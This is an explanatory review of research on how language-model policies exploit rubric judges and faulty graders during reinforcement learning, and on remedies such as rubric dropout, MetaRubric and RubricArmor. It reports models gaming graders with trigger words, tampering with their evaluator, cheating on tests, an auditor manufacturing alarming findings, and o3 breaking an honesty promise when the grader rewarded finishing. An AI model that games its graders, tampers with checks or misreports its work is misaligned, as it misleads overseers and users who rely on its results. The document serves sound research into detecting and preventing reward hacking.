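Mahmoud and colleagues studied what a policy learns when it trains against rubrics for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection that language models wrote with the help of reference responses. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers on the same criteria, but training did not use its grades.

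Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge marked as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15% to 21% | stayed at 19% to 28% |

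By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged that about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things the answers didn't contain. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more, because some borderline criteria flip between met and unmet from one checkpoint to the next, and these make up more of the new credits once real progress slows. But the answers also got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, the same policy climbed from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

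The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 wrongly credited cases, and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. For example, a criterion might require a treatment and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the treatment.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer never stated, because it seemed to follow from the rest.
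- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related but different claim, or merely a mention of the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge reduces the number of errors without changing the mix.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tests the second type directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that a chosen criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The required content did affect the verdict, but much less than it should have. Some of the original answers may already have lacked that content, in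 which case the same grading error had occurred during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues' table of judge errors is also easy to misread, because its false positive "rates" are shares of all verdicts, not just of the unmet criteria. In each row, the agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For medical answers, the table lists false positives of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. In a sample of the untrained model's medical answers, about 29% of the rubric weight was met. If that also held for the answers in the table, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria (10.3/71). Another candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 37.1% in the table, which would make its false positive rate about 52%.

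The panel consists of language models, so it can be wrong too. To test it, the researchers compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each subject. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 75 to 76, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80. These scores support the finding that the weak judge was worse than the panel, but they don't show that the panel was better than the strong judge. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the strong judge's new credits, and some of those rejections may have been mistakes.

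Running such a panel throughout training takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning signal that needs no other model. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The judge's own score gave no such warning. They ran each configuration only once, but the signal also worked for the two larger policies.

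### When correct marks favour a worse answer

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can't penalise something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it didn't.

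| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. The strong judge helped, since the overall rating fell more than twice as much in the medical run with the weak judge, but a better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric.

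The rubrics may explain why the answers grew. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy these criteria with boilerplate and no real thought about safety.

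*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric's 16 criteria call for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the condition that each appear at least twice. Two other criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but a policy can score higher by sacrificing them.

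This imbalance is hard to avoid. An expert can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer can be false, misleading or off the point. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many of these at once, but the judge then has to find the errors itself, without a reference, which is the task rubrics were supposed to make easier.

The panel's preference for the untrained model depends partly on the researchers' prompt, which told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counts errors, so a long answer gets a lower rating than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. As answers to a question met more of the criteria for including something, they tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. Counting errors still seems right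 for medical advice, since one wrong dose can do harm no matter how many true statements surround it. But no doctors compared the two models' answers, so it is unclear how many people would share the panel's preference.

The same result was milder on HealthBench, where physicians put 76.1% of the rubric weight on things to include and 22.5% on things to avoid. The trained model lost 0.42 points on correctness and 1.38 on conciseness, but only 0.24 overall. This is consistent with better-balanced rubrics doing less damage, but the difference in questions could also explain it. A proper test would train one policy on the original rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more weight on errors.

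### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a template that meets the criterion "well organised" earns the same points at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore remove a random part of each rubric at every step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Random removal doesn't make such a template less profitable on average. If each criterion drops out with probability *f*, every answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *f*, and the training method rescales it anyway. What changes is the noise. The variance of the lead is

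*f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w*ₖ² *δ*ₖ²

where *δ*ₖ is the difference between the answer's mark on criterion *k* and the group's average mark. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points because of a single criterion with weight 6, and another leads by 6 points spread over six criteria with weight 1, with every *δ*ₖ equal to 1. At *f* = 0.5, the variance is 9 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. The policy gets a steadier signal for being better in many ways than for exploiting one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as a proven explanation.

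They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade the trained models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows Sonnet's grades for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

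Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On the science questions, the policy trained with dropout still lost 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. In both subjects, training on the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Stopping at the right time requires a stronger judge or some other warning signal, but it is needed only at occasional checkpoints.

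The benefit is also hard to separate from chance, because nearly every configuration was run only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. With half the criteria dropped, it scored 26.2 on the first run, well above the 23.2 without dropout, but only 23.1 on a repeat. The larger medical policy did slightly worse with about 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

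A variant drops criteria that repeat one another together, as a block. If two criteria reward the same thing and each drops out separately half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a block makes both absent half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that blocks improved the late score in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the medical setting with repeated runs and compares the later run of each kind. In the earlier pair, block dropout did worse, at 25.1 compared with 26.2.

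*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) takes a less random approach. It divides a rubric into dimensions and balances them during training, because the total reward can hide what is happening in each one. It also reports good results from combining the rubric with a reward for overall preference. This could help with faults that no criterion mentions, although overall ratings bring back the biases toward length and formatting that rubrics were meant to avoid.

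### Revising the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the rubric and how answers are scored. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that mentions regional differences but never asks where the patient lives should get no credit for asking. For most tasks, a small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's response, and the policy gets more reward when the small model succeeds.

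After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, and rewrites criteria that proved unclear. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Grades using the new wording must match a panel's marks on separate answers more closely than before, and a reviewing model must confirm that the requirement hasn't changed. Without these safeguards, the rubric could gradually change to reward whatever the policy already does.

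The best test of the result is PubMedQA, a dataset of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research with labeled correct answers. Accuracy with MetaRubric was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary training on a fixed rubric. But switching to another training algorithm produced most of that gain. MetaRubric beat the best of three such algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run per configuration.

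It is also unclear which part of the method helps. With Qwen3-4B, freezing the rubric but keeping the other changes lowered the score on the hard part of HealthBench by 3.17 points, more than MetaRubric's entire advantage over ordinary training on that benchmark. Yet when Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final rubric, it recovered only 5.0% of the improvement over the untrained model on that benchmark, and 20.7% on a set of dental images. They take this as evidence that the sequence of revisions matters, because each revision responds to the mistakes the policy is making at the time. If so, a developer can't revise a rubric once and reuse it for the next model. These results come from single runs, so chance could also explain part of the pattern.

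### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, RubricArmor, which looks for gaps in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and a second model confirms the fault. A third rewrites the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric checks the location too.

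In tests on pairs of responses where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics scored that one higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

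The evidence from training is weaker. Policies trained with these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models, but some of the margins were tiny, and GPT-4.1 judged all the answers. The policies also led when the scoring controlled for length and style, which suggests that padding alone doesn't explain their lead. The researchers didn't track whether the policies found new gaps during training. An attacking model can only close the gaps it finds, and the repaired rubric in the example still allows an answer to put Paris on the wrong river.

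## Which grader errors a model learns to exploit

Policies trained on rubrics learned to get credit for things their answers didn't contain. But graders make many other mistakes that no policy learns to exploit. Which mistakes a policy learns to exploit depends on how training turns grades into updates.

### From grades to updates

Many of the training runs described so far use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. This is the loop outlined at the start, in which the update favours answers that score above their group's average. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

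*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + ε)

The mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to that question, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage.

If the grader accepts two of eight answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer, right or wrong, has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

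### Why random errors mostly slow learning

An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the answer. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy on a question. Right answers then earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR, so the mean reward is *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR. Subtracting this mean gives the average lead of each kind of answer:

Right answers: TPR − mean = (1 − *a*) × (TPR − FPR)

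Wrong answers: FPR − mean = −*a* × (TPR − FPR)

Right answers therefore lead wrong ones by TPR − FPR, which is the grader's discrimination, *J*. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ, so the difference in advantage is *J*/σ. *Rate or Fate?* uses this to derive how accuracy changes over time in a simplified model with learning rate η:

d*a*/d*t* = η × (*J*/σ) × *a*²(1 − *a*)²

Accuracy rises if *J* is positive and falls if it is negative. Random errors that leave *J* positive change only how fast accuracy rises. If *a* is zero, accuracy stays at zero even with a perfect grader, because the policy never writes a right answer for the update to reinforce.

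Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues (2026) measured for two graders on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its discrimination is 0.896. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its discrimination is 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.502. If all these errors were random, right answers' lead over wrong ones would be a little over half as large under the judge as under the rule checker, but the policy would eventually reach the same accuracy with either grader.

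Policies can learn despite much more random error than this. In an experiment the survey also describes, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and right ones earned nothing, so *J* was only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The policy's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. When rewards were reversed on half the questions, *J* was zero and the policy didn't learn.

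The formula is less reliable for other models and training setups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. Training runs also end after a fixed time and often include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. In code experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

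Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used one, and most of the tasks were mathematical. This matters because some Qwen models improve on maths benchmarks even when the rewards carry no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

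### When the policy can produce the error itself

The judge in the MATH-500 comparison probably doesn't make its mistakes at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a grader's errors depend on something in the answer. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each run, they added one kind of error to an otherwise error-free checker. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

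| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
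| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time at the sampling setting used in training. Training with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, but training with one that accepted every answer containing the word "python" nearly eliminated the ability to do the task. The pattern was the same in three repeated runs and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

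The two rewarded words did different amounts of damage because they affected the rest of the answer differently. When "Certainly" was rewarded, the policy put it at the start and then worked through the problem much as before. Soon nearly every answer contained the word and earned the reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and accuracy stopped improving. When "python" was rewarded, the policy wrote something like a program, followed by an invented output. Nothing ran the program, so the number was usually wrong.

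A checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how much it would harm the model. In another test, the researchers halved the range of the checker that accepted nearby answers, leaving only numbers above the right answer or only numbers below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse. They probably learned from the one-sided range to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

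Wrong rejections were much less dangerous, even when they were very common. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector, and then it improved too. Training pushes a policy away from features that trigger wrong rejections, and the policy can usually still solve the problem without them.

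### How common the feature is at the start

A policy can only learn to exploit a feature that it sometimes produces. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote "python" during training, so the grader's error had no effect.

For OLMo3-7B, they also tried 51 three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of its answers, and trained a separate copy of the model with each phrase as the trigger. For each phrase *t*, they calculated a conditional advantage:

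*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\* over the answers that contain *t*

Here *A*\* is the advantage an answer would get from a perfect grader. *C*(*t*) is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be right more often than other answers to the same question. The researchers describe four of the phrases in detail.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
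|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases are a normal part of working through a problem. They became more common along with right answers until every answer earned the reward, and progress stopped early. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" also accompanied wrong answers but was half as common, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it.

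The rarer phrase may have disappeared because it had to compete with right answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, uses this rule for how much a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch under GRPO:

Δθ = κη × π × *Ā*

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, *Ā* is their average advantage, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The report fitted κη to one run and compared the rule's predictions with 318 runs. Frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than frequency alone.

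Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, 5% are wrong but contain a rewarded phrase, and 75% are wrong and earn nothing. Right answers and wrong answers with the phrase have the same advantage, since both earn a reward of 1. But right answers are four times as common, so their log-weight grows four times as fast. They soon make up most of the answers, and by then the reward for using the phrase is barely above average. If the first two percentages were swapped, wrong answers with the phrase would become the majority in the same way. *Rate or Fate?* derives a similar result, in which the most common of several equally rewarded kinds of answer eventually replaces the others.

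This is a simplification, because some habits are easier to learn than others. "Reason step by" won out over right answers even though it was slightly less common at the start. Repeating a prompt is presumably easier to learn than decimal arithmetic.

Some grader errors share no feature that a model could learn to reproduce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. Those programs look like honest attempts and have nothing in common except being wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on a held-out check, and that wrong programs weren't accepted more often over 800 updates.

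### A steady payoff and scarce honest success

Egashira and colleagues also tried rewarding the word "python" only some of the time. When the grader rewarded the word in half of the answers that contained it, the policy didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on the true grades, so changing how often the grader rewards the word can't lower it.

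A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer containing "python" now scored 0.5 on average, while a right answer always scored 1. Once the group's average reward passed 0.5, using the word in a wrong answer became a disadvantage. When the word was rewarded 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 updates. Even if every answer contained the word, right answers still scored 1 and wrong ones averaged 0.8, so the policy could still learn to prefer right answers. At 100%, wrong answers containing the word also score 1, which removes that difference.

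A model is also more likely to learn an exploit when its honest answers rarely earn a reward, because the exploit then has a larger advantage over them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang (2026) in which the model being trained could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Early attempts failed and the model went back to solving the problems, but later attempts succeeded. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up tampering with the evaluator in 99.9% of its answers and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

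A policy is most likely to learn to superficially copy good answers when it already produces the rewarded feature fairly often, the feature earns the reward nearly every time, and right answers are rare or hard to produce. All three conditions held in Zhou's maths experiment, where the policy solved only a fifth of the problems and the judge accepted most wrong answers.

Developers can change these conditions without replacing the grader. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for one update in ten and the faulty one for the rest, and the policies rewarded for "Certainly" or for nearby answers kept improving. These policies kept using the rewarded feature, but because it always earned full reward from the faulty checker, only the perfect checker's grades distinguished one answer from another. For "python", the researchers had to use the perfect checker on every second update to prevent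 the collapse.

### How soon policies find a judge's weaknesses

The arithmetic experiments used artificial errors, but policies have also found weaknesses that nobody built into a judge. In one case from the survey, a judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94.3% of the policy's outputs eventually became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the policy settled into submitting empty answers within about 170 updates.

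Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the timing more carefully by building eight biases into judges that graded with rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, but never the other two. The policies began exploiting a bias later if it had less to do with the task. This makes sense if a feature has to appear by chance before training can reinforce it, because features connected to the task appear more often in ordinary answers.

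A few examples of an exploit can also make it easier for a model to learn. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), six models first trained on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated by changing the test. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their true performance only stalled.

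*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes searching for exploitable grader errors before training starts. The method generates many types of wrong answers and looks for those that a simple checker accepts but a stricter one rejects. With a deliberately faulty maths checker, random search found such an answer within two tries in 94 of 100 runs. The pool contained many wrong answers designed to exploit the checker, and Ray didn't train a language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model would find these errors during training. It does show that one careless rule, such as accepting the first number in the text, can let through many wrong answers.

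Using a stronger judge may hide the problem instead of preventing it. Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against several judges and used a stronger "gold" judge as the standard. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited judges of every size when the judges didn't reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but partly because their outputs exploited its errors too. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark. An audit with a stronger judge can therefore miss errors that this judge shares with the one used in training.

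Some evidence also comes from outside mathematics and the Qwen family. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that investigates other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation on its own, either for how concerning its findings were or for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions that its investigation hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

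### Learning what the grader wants

So far, policies have exploited errors by producing a feature and being rewarded for it. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. With enough information about the grader, it could then exploit an error the first time the error came up.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that follows its grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its users' preferences, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another, and the other learned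 the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the way it learned that the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

The conflict is needed because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may assume that users prefer it too. To test the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party in each case.

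They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
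|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests that measured only coding style, later stages also tended to favor the grader more over users and leaders, though the trend varied between tests. The results changed comparatively little when two other parties, such as users and leaders, conflicted, which makes it less likely that later stages were simply more responsive to the documents.

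Training a model on one kind of exploit may make it more likely to use others. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The o3 stages came from a single training run, and the released model also had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published stages from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Both results may be right, since Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training.

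The difference may be partly due to how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reasoning about the grader more likely to emerge. The rule from the *Beam Model Technical Report* can illustrate why. Suppose each training task has its own exploit, which appears in 5% of answers to that task, while reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of answers to every task and earns the same reward. With one task, the exploit grows five times as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 100 equally common tasks, each exploit gets only a hundredth of the training, so reasoning about the grader grows 20 times as fast as any one exploit. If reasoning about the grader were rarer to begin with, it would take more tasks for it to outgrow the individual exploits.

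In real training, though, reasoning about the grader takes extra work and can lead to the wrong guess. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use such measurements to find and change the tasks or graders that encourage models to reason about the grader, instead of trying to train the habit away afterwards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training it away could fail, because a model that correctly guesses how the new grader scores answers would earn full reward and keep the habit.

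## Training a model to reproduce demonstrations of good behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to reproduce demonstrations collected in advance from people or a stronger model. Nothing scores the model's own answers during this training, so the model can't earn a reward by answering with a lone bracket. But this is still grading by resemblance, because training minimises the difference between the model's predictions and the demonstrated text.

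### What the loss rewards

That quantity is the loss. For a question *x* and a demonstration *y*\* with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

L = −log π(*y*\* | *x*) = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

At each step, the model receives the question and the demonstration so far, and assigns a probability to the demonstration's next token. The penalty is larger when that probability is lower. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01.

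Suppose each word in the earlier sentence "the tank holds 40 litres of water" is one token. One model predicts "14" instead of "40", so it gives "40" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other words in the sentence 0.95. Another model usually writes "contains" instead of "holds", so it gives "holds" 0.01 and each of the other words, including "40", 0.95. The loss is 4.9 for both models, because using a different verb adds as much to the loss as getting the number wrong.

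Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the loss has the same gradient as a kind of reinforcement learning with an extremely strict matcher. Suppose the policy writes an output *y* and earns 1 if it is identical to the demonstration and 0 otherwise. If each reward is then divided by the probability of the output, the average update is the same as in fine-tuning:

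∇L = −E[ [*y* = *y*\*] / π(*y* | *x*) × ∇log π(*y* | *x*) ]

The division compensates for how rarely the policy would write the demonstration on its own. It also gives unlikely text a very large influence. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets 100 times the weight it would have if the loss were −*p*, where *p* is the token's probability.

Wu and colleagues removed this extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked maths solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 21.3 to 23.6, while the altered loss raised it to 37.2. But in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the altered loss did better than the ordinary one when the demonstrations were short solutions, but much worse when they were reasoning that averaged about 9,000 tokens. Two models trained with it on the long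 reasoning wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 under the ordinary loss. Although some unlikely tokens are accidents of wording, a model has to learn the ones that mark where a long argument backtracks or stops.

### Why many rules fit the same demonstrations

The loss depends only on the texts in the training set. Two rules that would produce those texts equally well get the same loss, even if they lead to opposite behaviour elsewhere. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, all of these doctors are family medicine specialists. An assistant could learn to recommend doctors who take time to explain the options or doctors who specialise in family medicine, and nothing in the patient's choices favours one rule over the other.

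A model can learn a rule much broader than its demonstrations. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before the fine-tuning, a judge considered more than 95% of the model's answers to a set of test questions acceptable. After training on bad career advice, the model gave harmful answers most often to questions about safety, but also to questions about its worldview and everyday relationships. The examples fit the rule "give bad career advice", but they also fit broader rules such as "give bad advice" or "be a character who doesn't care about people".

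Such effects are hard to predict from what the demonstrations are supposed to teach. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on each of 49 values separately, using either demonstrations or pairs of better and worse responses, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured changes. Similarity between the models' internal activations, when they processed examples of each value, reached 0.45. A perfect measure of this type could have reached about 0.89, so most of the pattern remained unexplained.

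### An early warning about imitation

In 2023, many developers hoped to bring small open models up to ChatGPT's level by training them on its outputs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using conversations that people had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. About 70 crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

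The researchers then compared the style of the answers with ChatGPT's. The last column gives the same measurements for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt, which is roughly the closest match one could expect.

| | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens of imitation | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
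| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

However, accuracy fell. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, dropped from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model wrote an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

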